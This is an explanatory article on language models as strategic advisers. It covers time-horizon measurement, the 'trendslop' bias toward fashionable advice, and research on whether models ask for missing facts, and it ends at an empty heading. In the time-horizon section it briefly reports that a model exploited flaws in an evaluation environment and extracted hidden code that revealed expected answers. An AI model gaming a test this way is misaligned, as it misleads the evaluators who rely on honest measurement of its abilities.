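# Language models and long-term strategic judgement: missing context, overconfidence and thin training data

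## What is strategic judgement, and how does it differ from the tasks models are trained on?

Strategic judgement means choosing a course of action that commits resources and is hard to reverse, and whose results are late and unclear. People facing such choices have long paid consultants for advice, and can now also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which responds to text with text.

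Suppose a forty-person firm sells stock-control software to independent pharmacies, whose number falls a little every year. A hospital group has offered the firm a two-year contract for a new product, and the work would take half of its engineers. The owner has to decide whether to sign.

A good answer recommends the course that the full facts would favour or, if the owner has not supplied those facts, names the ones that could reverse the recommendation. For example, the hospital group may have a habit of hiring its suppliers' staff and then building the software itself, or a wholesaler may be about to give the pharmacies a free rival product, which would make staying put the riskier choice. A bad answer may be wrong only in detail, such as rightly recommending signing but setting the price ten per cent too low, or it may recommend the opposite of what the full facts would favour. Both kinds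 of bad answer can be equally fluent, and the owner may need years to find out which one they received. Even then, the result is weak evidence of the answer's quality, because it also depends on luck.

### Five features of a strategic decision

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) draws on decades of management research to list five features that make strategic decisions unusually difficult. The pharmacy firm's choice has all of them. Its parts are complex and interdependent, because signing changes whom the firm should hire, how fast it can fix faults for its old customers and what it can charge them. The stakes are high. The commitments run over several periods and the firm can only partly undo them, since pharmacies that leave during two years of neglect may not come back. Feedback is late, and it is noisy because sales also depend on interest rates, drug prices and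 the quality of one salesperson. The uncertainty is deep, meaning that the situation has no clear precedent and no rule for working out the odds.

A machine may be able to do a task well even if it is complex and the stakes are high. Allen and McDonald point out that earlier AI systems surpassed human experts at chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft II. Like many strategic decisions, a chess move can't be undone, and the result comes only at the end of the game. But a chess program can play millions of games under the same rules, whereas a business owner signs a particular contract only once. The older systems needed well-structured, repeatable data, which Allen and McDonald say are "rarely, if ever, present" in real strategic decisions.

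A single request for advice can also contain several kinds of question. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) define strategy as selecting actions to bring about a desired future, and they sort its questions into four levels by the causal reasoning required. At the lowest level, the owner asks how many pharmacies will remain in three years if the decline continues. The second level concerns the effect of a familiar action, such as another price cut. The third concerns actions that the firm has never tried but that resemble things others have done, such as selling through a wholesaler. At the highest level, the owner asks what new kind of business would free the firm from the pharmacies altogether. The higher levels depart from observed data, so a model that forecasts very well can still be poor at making the choice the forecast is meant to inform. Csaszar and colleagues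 expect AI to enter strategy "where its performance is most measurable" rather than where the reasoning goes deepest.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word or fragment throughout an enormous amount of text, including business histories and case studies. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. This stage gives the model its facts, its fluency and much of its ability to reason.

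Next, people compare answers to the same request, and the developer tunes the model towards the answers they prefer. A rater who compares two replies to the pharmacy owner can judge clarity, tact and plausibility, but can't take into account how the firm will be doing three years later.

The next stage of training is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model tries a task many times, an automatic test passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. This method suits code and mathematics because software can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, compare a final answer with the known one, or check a formal proof line by line. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that this training has driven the gains in both fields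 and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Coding has something in common with strategy, since large programs are also complex and interdependent. The two differ mostly in the consequences of failure and in what can be learned from it. A failed attempt at a coding task uses a little computing time, the next attempt starts from exactly the same state, and each result reflects only that attempt. A decision like the hospital contract can't be repeated from the same starting point.

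Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that the difference between checkable and uncheckable work is a matter of degree. The standard techniques still work on slower tasks but take longer, and models carry over some skill from checkable tasks to the others. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify skills, including strategic thinking, and complains that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. This is a strong objection to the view that the gap is permanent, though Todd concedes that there is a gap now.

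### Long tasks and long horizons

The phrase "long horizon" can mean that a task takes a long time, or that a long stretch, in time or in number of decisions, separates an action from the consequences by which one should judge it. The second meaning is the one that matters for strategy. A programmer who spends a week rebuilding a payment system has a long task, but tests at the end of the week show whether the system works. The pharmacy owner may decide in an afternoon and then wait three years for the consequences.

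The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, mainly concerns long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then has the model attempt every task in six separate runs and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

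$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty and not of how long the model works unattended; on tasks they complete, AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) are typically several times faster than people. Nor does the 50% mean a coin toss on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

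Time horizon estimates have risen fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people sixteen hours or more. Cheating has added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if the cheating runs are scored as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they are scored as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust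 measurement.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure for METR on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the technology publication The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind the new figures are estimates.

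The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

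None of this addresses the pharmacy owner's difficulty. METR picks self-contained, well-specified tasks with success criteria that a computer can score. Its typical multi-hour task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault. Like strategy, this requires sustained work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, but the model can find out at once whether the system runs. The contract question might take a consultant two days, well within the measured range, but no test exists that could score the answer.

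METR's tasks require no prior familiarity with a project, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to estimate the gap between METR's tasks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison covers research work whose results arrive fairly soon, so the messiness of real work may account for a large gap even without a long delay before the consequences appear.

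### What models can do, and the puzzle

The models of December 2026 are very capable at work with a clear test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Leading models finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

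Models have settled questions that had defeated mathematicians, but they have done less well on tasks that call for judgement. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful, although by Faisal's account Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is a strategic decision, and METR has only a few tasks that call for judgement. A business simulation called Back Bay Battery comes closer to testing strategic judgement, and Allen and McDonald found that leading models of mid-to-late 2025 did worse in it than both earlier models and MBA students.

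### Three claims

People who distrust strategic advice from language models say it sounds right but recommends the wrong course. Their explanation conflates three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One is that the model lacks context, meaning the facts it has about the particular situation when it answers. The owner's two-hundred-word description doesn't mention the hospital group's habit of poaching staff. Even a flawless reasoner would go wrong here unless it asked. If missing context were the only problem, it would be fairly easy to fix by supplying the facts or building models that ask for them.

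Overconfidence is a separate problem from missing context. When a well-calibrated adviser claims to be 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time, and an overconfident one is right less often. A model with no information about the wholesaler's plans could still be well calibrated if it described the decision as close and listed the facts that would decide it, while having every relevant document would not prevent a model from being overconfident. Overconfidence does practical harm because a confident tone discourages the owner from making the phone call that would have changed the answer.

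The remaining claim is that models have little training data for strategic judgement. Many plans and results are on record, but few records link a plan, the reasons for it and the facts known at the time to what followed years later. Reinforcement learning can hardly make up for this when each reward takes years to arrive. If this claim is right, extra facts will help less than one would hope, since the model has had little chance to learn how much weight to give each one. But what models learn from code, mathematics and ordinary text may carry over to strategy, as Todd expects. Thin data would then matter little, even if the model still lacked facts about the firm or was still overconfident.

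## What strategic advice do models give?

When researchers make a language model choose between two opposed business strategies, it usually picks the one that management writers currently praise, whichever firm the question describes. The main evidence is an experiment by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), published in the Harvard Business Review as *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*.

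Seven models took part, among them GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each had to pick a side in seven choices:

- exploration (investing in something new and uncertain) or exploitation (getting more from what already works)
- centralised or decentralised decisions
- the short term or the long term
- competing with other firms or collaborating with them
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (a distinctive product that customers will pay more for) or commodification (a standard product that sells on price)
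- automation of people's work or augmentation (technology that helps people do it)

The researchers ran each choice 50 times. They then ran more than 15,000 trials varying the wording of the question, and more than 15,000 varying the company, from start-ups to conglomerates. They expected a mixture of answers if the models were working from the details of each case (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*).

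In the study, the models almost always chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, they preferred the long term even when short-term measures might decide whether the firm survived. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* also lists collaboration among their preferences, and quotes a social-media post claiming that every model gave the same answer every time.

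That claim goes too far, because the models disagreed about exploration and exploitation. ChatGPT tended to recommend exploring, while others leaned towards exploitation (and GPT-5 did the opposite when it had to allocate money). The pharmacy firm's hospital contract involves this choice, so one model might advise the owner to sign it and another might advise against it.

### What moved the answers, and how far

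On two of the seven choices, rewording the question and asking for pros and cons before the answer changed the results by less than 2%. Swapping the order of the two options cut the favoured answer by 19%, and adding details about the company shifted answers by 11% on average.

Swapping the order of the two options changed the models' answers more than the average company description did, even though the order has no bearing on the firm and an adviser should ignore it. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for a single manipulation and the other is an average over many descriptions. Still, this is the most worrying result in the study. It also changes the headline finding a little, because a preference that weakens when the options are swapped is not a firm one.

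*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found something similar in "bandit" tasks, in which a model chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Small accidental asymmetries, such as which option came first in the prompt, led to stable preferences. The models also explored too little when they were uncertain, which is when trying the other option would have been most informative. The pharmacy owner can easily check for order effects by asking twice, with the options reversed the second time, and distrusting any recommendation that changes.

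The 11% is harder to interpret because the study's choices have no known right answers, so nobody knows how large the shift should have been. Suppose differentiation is the better course for a share $p$ of firms. A model that always recommends it is then wrong for the remaining $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the model is right for 90% of firms and does better than a consultant who studies each firm carefully and gets 85% right. If $p$ is 0.5, the model does no better than a coin toss. The experiment showed that the advice depends only weakly on the firm, but it did not measure $p$, so how often the advice is bad remains unknown.

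For some of the choices, $p$ may well be high. Only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs, and it is usually a big one, whereas many firms can be distinctive. A forty-person software company is unlikely to win a price war against a wholesaler that gives its product away. IBTimes UK notes that some people see the models' advice as a useful reminder of established business principles. The uniform preference for the long term is harder to defend, since a firm that can't pay its staff next month may not survive long enough to benefit from a long-term plan.

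The kind of detail added to a prompt also matters. Knowing that a firm is a start-up or a conglomerate rarely settles whether it should compete on price. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small pre-registered replication, suggests that more specific facts have more effect. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the choices, using three kinds of prompt. GPT-4o favoured the fashionable options when the prompt was generic, but completely reversed its advice when given specific facts about the organisation. It also gave a direct recommendation 98% of the time, up from 72%. The original study, by contrast, found only a small average shift. The replication's 240 runs, about ten for each combination of model, choice and prompt, are too few to overturn the larger experiment, but they suggest that the 11% partly reflects how little information the company descriptions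 gave the models.

### "Trendslop" and its cause

Romasanta and colleagues coined "trendslop" for the tendency of models to choose trendy ideas over reasoned solutions, building on "slop", a common word for careless AI-generated text. In a summary for New York University's Stern School of Business, Levina compares such a model to a recent business-school graduate who repeats whatever is in fashion, whether or not it suits the case.

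They attribute this to the training text. In articles, blogs and social media posts, people writing about business praise "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration", and treat "commodification" and "hierarchy" as faintly shameful. A model trained to continue such text learns the same preferences. According to the Duisburg-Essen account, models also absorb mostly recent management writing and neglect older theory, such as Michael Porter's case for cost leadership, the strategy of having lower costs than anyone else in the industry. Porter considered it one of the main ways to win, and many discount retailers have succeeded with it.

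This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not trace any answer to particular training text or compare models trained on different text. The article is also a summary for managers and omits the exact prompts, settings and statistical tests, which makes rival explanations hard to rule out.

A rival explanation is that models are later tuned towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters may like advice that sounds cooperative and kind to employees, whatever the business literature favours. The replication has some evidence for this. When its author told the models to argue for the unfashionable side, GPT-4o failed to comply in 27.5% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75%. The gap was widest on collaboration versus competition, where Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive, winner-takes-all competition. The author attributes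 this to values instilled by reinforcement learning.

Results from games also support this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies had become similarly good at competing but differed in their willingness to cooperate, which also changed between generations of the same model. Companies train on broadly similar text from the internet, so later training probably explains much of this variation. If so, a preference such as "collaborate" could weaken or reverse with a new release, and the owner would have no warning. Both the original trendslop study and the replication used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so their percentages describe models that developers have since replaced.

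### The hybrid trap

A forced choice is an artificial way to ask for advice. When the researchers let the models answer openly, the models often recommended both options, such as telling a firm to differentiate and also have the lowest costs. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes recommended both even when asked for only one. Romasanta and colleagues call this habit of recommending both options the hybrid trap.

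Trying to combine low costs with a distinctive product is a trap because the two goals compete for the same resources. Low costs come from a standard product, high volume and few extras. A distinctive product needs spending on design, service and features that only some customers want. A firm that attempts both may end up with a product that is neither cheap nor distinctive, and staff who don't know which goal takes priority when the two conflict. A model might tell the pharmacy owner that the firm should sign the hospital contract and keep investing in its existing customers. This prudent-sounding advice doesn't say who will fix the pharmacies' software when the contract takes half of the engineers.

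Help from a model may also lead people to consider more options when they should be narrowing them down. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, found that students with a model's help produced more alternatives but with less strategic focus.

The test is somewhat unfair, because the researchers count a model as biased if it picks one side and as unfocused if it recommends both. Some mixed strategies are sensible. The owner could offer the hospital group a three-month paid pilot that takes four engineers, and learn something before committing twenty. Unlike the trap, this plan states the resources it needs, a limit and a point at which to decide. When a model is asked only to choose between differentiation and low cost, the best response would often be to say which facts about the firm would settle the choice, but a test that accepts only one of two words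 cannot credit that answer.

### McBride's argument that models repeat the common view

Even if the fashionable advice is sound for most firms, it might be useless for beating competitors who receive it too. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that this weakness follows from how language models work.

The argument starts with how a model predicts the next word. The model gives a few continuations most of the probability and a very large number of others almost none. The software then picks from the likely group, so continuations that were rare in the training text seldom appear. McBride calls models "mean articulation machines" because they are so good at expressing what people have typically written on a subject, though McBride says "mean" is a loose metaphor and not a literal average.

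Some of the supporting evidence comes from a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues. Models could apply a cipher common on the internet, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, but they failed at the same task when the shift was two or eight places. They also recalled the birthdays of very famous people 99% of the time, and those of people seldom mentioned on the internet about 23% of the time. McBride infers that models' strategic advice will be more reliable about well-known companies than about an obscure competitor.

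McBride draws on the management scholar Jay Barney's widely used account, in which a firm has a lasting advantage only if its resources or strategy are valuable, rare and hard to imitate. McBride reasons that a rare strategy usually contradicts something most people in the industry believe, since otherwise rivals would already have adopted it. A model's answers tend to follow what most people believe, so it will seldom propose such a strategy, and if every firm consults one, they will all adopt the same "best practices".

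McBride's main example is Apple's first iPhone. In 2006 the industry believed a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and, if it was expensive, a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five at once. McBride argues that a language model trained on everything written up to 2006 would have suggested an improved BlackBerry.

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride ranks strategic tasks from easy to hard and judges that models do well at summaries, standard frameworks, analogies and simple ideas, such as a loyalty programme for a fitness-equipment company. Causal reasoning and unusual strategies are harder. The hardest task is producing new ideas that contradict several accepted beliefs at once, and McBride concludes that models with the current design will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs.

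### Where the argument goes too far

The scientific half of that conclusion no longer holds after the mathematical results of 2026. A model can evidently lean towards common text and still reach a result that nobody had written down.

One reason is that common steps can add up to an uncommon whole. The probability of a text of $n$ fragments is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

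Even if a model always chose between just two very likely continuations, fifty such choices would allow $2^{50}$ different texts, about a quadrillion, and nearly all of them would be new. McBride accepts that models recombine familiar material but regards this as a lesser kind of creativity. The hard part is finding the few good combinations among the many bad ones. A mathematician can check a proof, but the owner of a firm has no comparable way to check an unusual strategy before trying it. McBride may therefore be right that models seldom supply a winning contrarian strategy, but for a different reason: models can produce rare ideas, but neither the model nor its user can identify which are good.

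The iPhone case is a thought experiment, and the nearest thing to a real test is weak. In a debate that Csaszar and colleagues published in the same journal issue, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin cites models that a University of Zurich team trained only on text from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. Felin reports that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time and can't reason usefully about the future. But they are tiny compared with commercial ones, so we can infer little from their failure about what a large model would have proposed in 2006.

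### Does advantage need an uncommon idea?

Felin thinks it does, and argues that value arises where people disagree. One study he cites, by Gius (2025), found that polarised opinions among judges were the best predictor of a start-up's success. Another, by Bonelli (2025), found that venture capitalists who adopted AI prediction tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ventures that occasionally became enormous. Bonelli studied statistical predictors rather than conversational advisers, but the same worry applies to language models.

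However, investors and owners want different things. A venture capitalist with fifty investments can still profit after forty failures if one of the others becomes the next Google. The pharmacy owner has only one firm, so a strategy with a small chance of huge success and a large chance of bankruptcy may be a bad one for them, however original it is.

In the Csaszar and colleagues debate, Karim Lakhani, who studies innovation at Harvard Business School, replies to Felin that most strategy recombines existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers built on thirty years of earlier research into flight. Lakhani cites a 2024 study by Boussioux and colleagues in which people working with AI produced more valuable and viable ideas than a human crowd did. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist in the same debate, cites the study as one of several that found AI ideas less novel and more incremental than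 human ones. The two readings are compatible because an idea can be less original and more useful, which may also help explain why experienced investors have rated AI-written business plans above those of entrepreneurs.

Firms can also get unusual results from a common idea. Csaszar points out that many companies had access to the internet in 1995, and that Amazon and Google drew ahead because they understood better what it made possible. A firm's advantage may lie in private data, speed or doing an ordinary thing well. Two firms that follow the advice to "differentiate" can build entirely different products, so the word alone doesn't push them into the same strategy. The crowding that McBride fears would happen if models also recommended the *same way* of being different, and a test with seven pairs of abstract words can't detect whether they do.

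### Can a prompt move a model away from the average?

According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, the researchers recommend asking explicitly for the best case for the unfashionable option, such as competing on price or concentrating on the next six months. This can help to some extent, but it depends on the model. In the replication, GPT-4o usually complied with such an instruction and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did not. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choice of words more random, is less promising. Random variation isn't the same as a considered alternative, and in the bandit experiments of *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, a higher temperature made behaviour more varied but also produced more badly formed answers.

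McBride gives a good reason to doubt that better prompting would solve the problem. A user can tell a model to reject an accepted belief, but someone must first know which belief is wrong. For example, an instruction in 2006 to design a phone without a keyboard would already have contained much of Apple's insight.

Csaszar would avoid the problem by replacing the single prompt with a wider search. One AI agent might propose a plan, another attack it, a third play the competitors and a fourth the customers, across thousands of candidate plans. The search would try rejecting many different beliefs, so the user would not need to guess in advance which one is mistaken. Csaszar offers this as a proposition for researchers to test, and it relies on some way of scoring the candidates. Without one, the owner could get excellent arguments both for and against signing the hospital contract and still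 not know which to follow.

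## What happens when the model lacks facts that decide the answer?

One missing fact can be enough to reverse a recommendation.

Consider a founder whose firm depends on one large customer and who asks a model whether to expand. Expanding gains 10 if the customer stays, in units of, say, £100,000. It loses 20 if the customer leaves, because the firm would be paying for staff and premises it no longer needs. Holding steady gains 0 in either case. If $p$ is the probability that the customer stays, expanding is worth

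$$10p-20(1-p)=30p-20$$

The model has no inside knowledge, so it uses the base rate, the share of comparable customers that stay. Suppose that share is 90% in public figures. Expanding is then worth 7, and the model recommends it. But the founder has noticed that the customer's new finance director no longer returns calls, and privately puts the chance that this customer stays at 40%. At 40%, expanding is worth −8, and the firm should hold.

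The break-even point is two thirds, where $30p-20=0$. If the founder's private estimate had been 75%, the model's figure would still have been too high, but its recommendation would not have changed. A missing fact changes the recommendation only if it moves the estimate past the break-even point. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) applies a similar test to business briefs that a model has to turn into an optimisation problem. Under this test, the model should ask about a gap in the brief if different ways of filling it would lead to different problems.

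### What a question is worth

Suppose the founder could find out for certain whether the customer will stay before committing any money. A founder who starts out 90% sure that the customer will stay expects to hear good news nine times in ten, and would then expand and gain 10. Otherwise, the founder would hold and gain 0. The average gain is 9, compared with 7 for expanding without finding out. The difference of 2 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from the best decision after learning something minus the expected gain from the best decision without it.

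The idea comes from decision theory, where Raiffa and Schlaifer set it out in 1961. *Value of Information* (2026) uses it to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, and actions $a$ with expected utility $EU$ (the probability-weighted value of each action),

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a EU(a\mid y)\Big]-\max_a EU(a)$$

The agent subtracts the burden of asking each question from that question's value, asks the one with the highest result, and acts once no question is worth the burden.

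The founder can only estimate how likely the customer is to stay, but the question is still worth asking. Suppose one founder in ten would answer 40% and the other nine would answer about 96%, which averages out at the public 90%. The answer changes the advice only for the one in ten, where it avoids a loss of £800,000, so the question is worth £80,000 on average and takes about a minute to answer. Asking more questions doesn't in itself make a model a better adviser, because an answer doesn't help if it wouldn't change the advice, a point that *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes formally.

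A model's overconfidence will also lead to too few questions. If the model estimated the chance at 99%, learning the truth would seem worth only 0.2, a tenth of its value at 90%.

### Four kinds of missing fact

A model could get a missing fact by asking questions, reading a longer brief, using memory of earlier conversations, or checking the company's records. Which of these works depends on why the fact is missing. The examples here come from the pharmacy software firm considering a hospital contract.

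| Why the fact is missing | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows it but did not write it | The hospital group tends to hire its suppliers' staff | Any of the four, though records help only if someone wrote the fact down |
| The user knows it but can't put it into words | The owner senses that the chief engineer has lost interest | Questions about particular events; emails and other traces in the records |
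| The user can't share it | A rival has made a confidential offer for the firm | Only a system that the firm has cleared to hold it; otherwise the owner can ask a "what if" question |
| Nobody knows it yet | The hospital group may or may not renew after two years | None of the four; a pilot, a delay or a plan that is cheap to reverse |

Unwritten facts are the easiest to recover, but people have trouble spotting what they have left out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often omit what seems obvious to them. Laypeople also omit facts because they don't know those facts matter, a problem that *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes among people seeking legal advice. The owner may never have thought the hospital group's hiring was relevant to a software contract.

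Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers rewrote a question after an AI research agent had answered it badly. In 176 of them, the final version contained information that the first one lacked, and in 45% of those 176 the first version had left out the scope, such as the period, place or population. Omissions like this also affect everyday advice. When the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning that the traveller was in the UK, all three gave information that wasn't relevant there.

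Questions work less well when people can't put what they know into words. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in software work, distinguishes whether a question is useful from whether the user can answer it. The founder might struggle to answer "How secure is the relationship?" but could easily say when the finance director last returned a call.

### Do models notice the gap and ask?

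Models usually don't ask for the missing facts. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave the incomplete questions to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. When all the removable details were gone, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing a gap in 55% to 74% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18%, and in the rest it stated an assumption and carried on. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% of runs or fewer.

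The resulting reports scored 26% to 65% lower on how well they met the original need. Their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. One question was originally about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

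Stating an assumption did not prevent the loss in quality. In three of the four conditions, quality fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they detected no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to detect only the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. An explicit assumption still shows the user where the advice could go wrong, but the scoring doesn't measure this benefit.

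Models can often recognise a gap when asked about it directly. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions like "Who was the president?", which has no answer without a year. Most models said such questions were ambiguous 60% to 80% of the time when asked, though they also said this of many clear questions. But when they were simply given an ambiguous question to answer, they nearly always answered it, and even the model that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. An easy remedy is for the owner to ask the model which missing facts could reverse its recommendation before asking for the recommendation itself.

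Newer agents differ widely in how often they ask for missing details. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from office, coding and other software tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of trials on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on another. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents then made confident wrong guesses.

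### How much does asking help?

In *LHAW*'s software-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every request when it had full instructions, 47% when details were missing, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user about them. Part of the drop to 47% comes from the test's design, because agents had always failed half of these requests in trials without the missing detail. The recovery to 78% is more informative, and it was incomplete even though the simulated user was always available and knew the answer.

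Asking for missing information can fully restore an agent's performance. On coding tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it scored with the original instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of coding trials and gained nothing, but it had already scored 79% by working out missing details itself. Frequent questions have a drawback, and GPT-5.2 gained less per question than most of the other models. Pu and colleagues also found that users can influence how often a model asks. Over 300 trials, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that a supervisor was waiting to answer them, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive.

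*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the kinds of information that a request can lack. The researchers tested five models as agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4, on 48 practical computing tasks. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the agent's average result on the complete request.

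| What the request left out | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimated, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero for missing constraints overstates the failure, because the benchmark scores agents on rules that nobody told them. But the agents could have asked what was off limits, and they rarely did. They finished as many tasks as before and broke the rules every time. This is perhaps the most troubling of the four results for strategic advice. If the pharmacy owner has promised existing customers never to drop a product and forgets to mention it, the model may produce a complete, polished plan that breaks the promise.

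How often an agent asks for missing facts also depends on its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests under one harness and in about 10% under the other three. A low rate is therefore partly the result of product decisions, which companies could change quickly.

Even a model that asks may stop too soon. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on puzzles that each lacked a known number of facts, from one to four, needed to settle the answer. In the logic puzzles, the models almost always recognised that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling the models the right number helped only a little,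 because they still asked about the wrong facts. They solved the puzzles once they had the facts, so their reasoning wasn't the obstacle.

A poor first question did little damage if the model kept asking. But in tasks based on clinical guidelines, asking the right questions in the wrong order led to worse answers, because earlier findings determine which later ones are relevant. The same is often true of strategic questions. For example, asking the owner how to staff the hospital contract is pointless before asking whether the firm could survive losing it.

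Training can make models better at asking for missing facts. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to ask questions when the answers would be valuable, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. It judged correctly whether an instruction needed a question 84% of the time. If that carries over to business advice, failing to ask about missing facts is one of the easier faults to fix in current models. But test developers know which fact is missing because they removed it, and nobody can set up a strategic decision with that much control.

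### Medicine, finance and law

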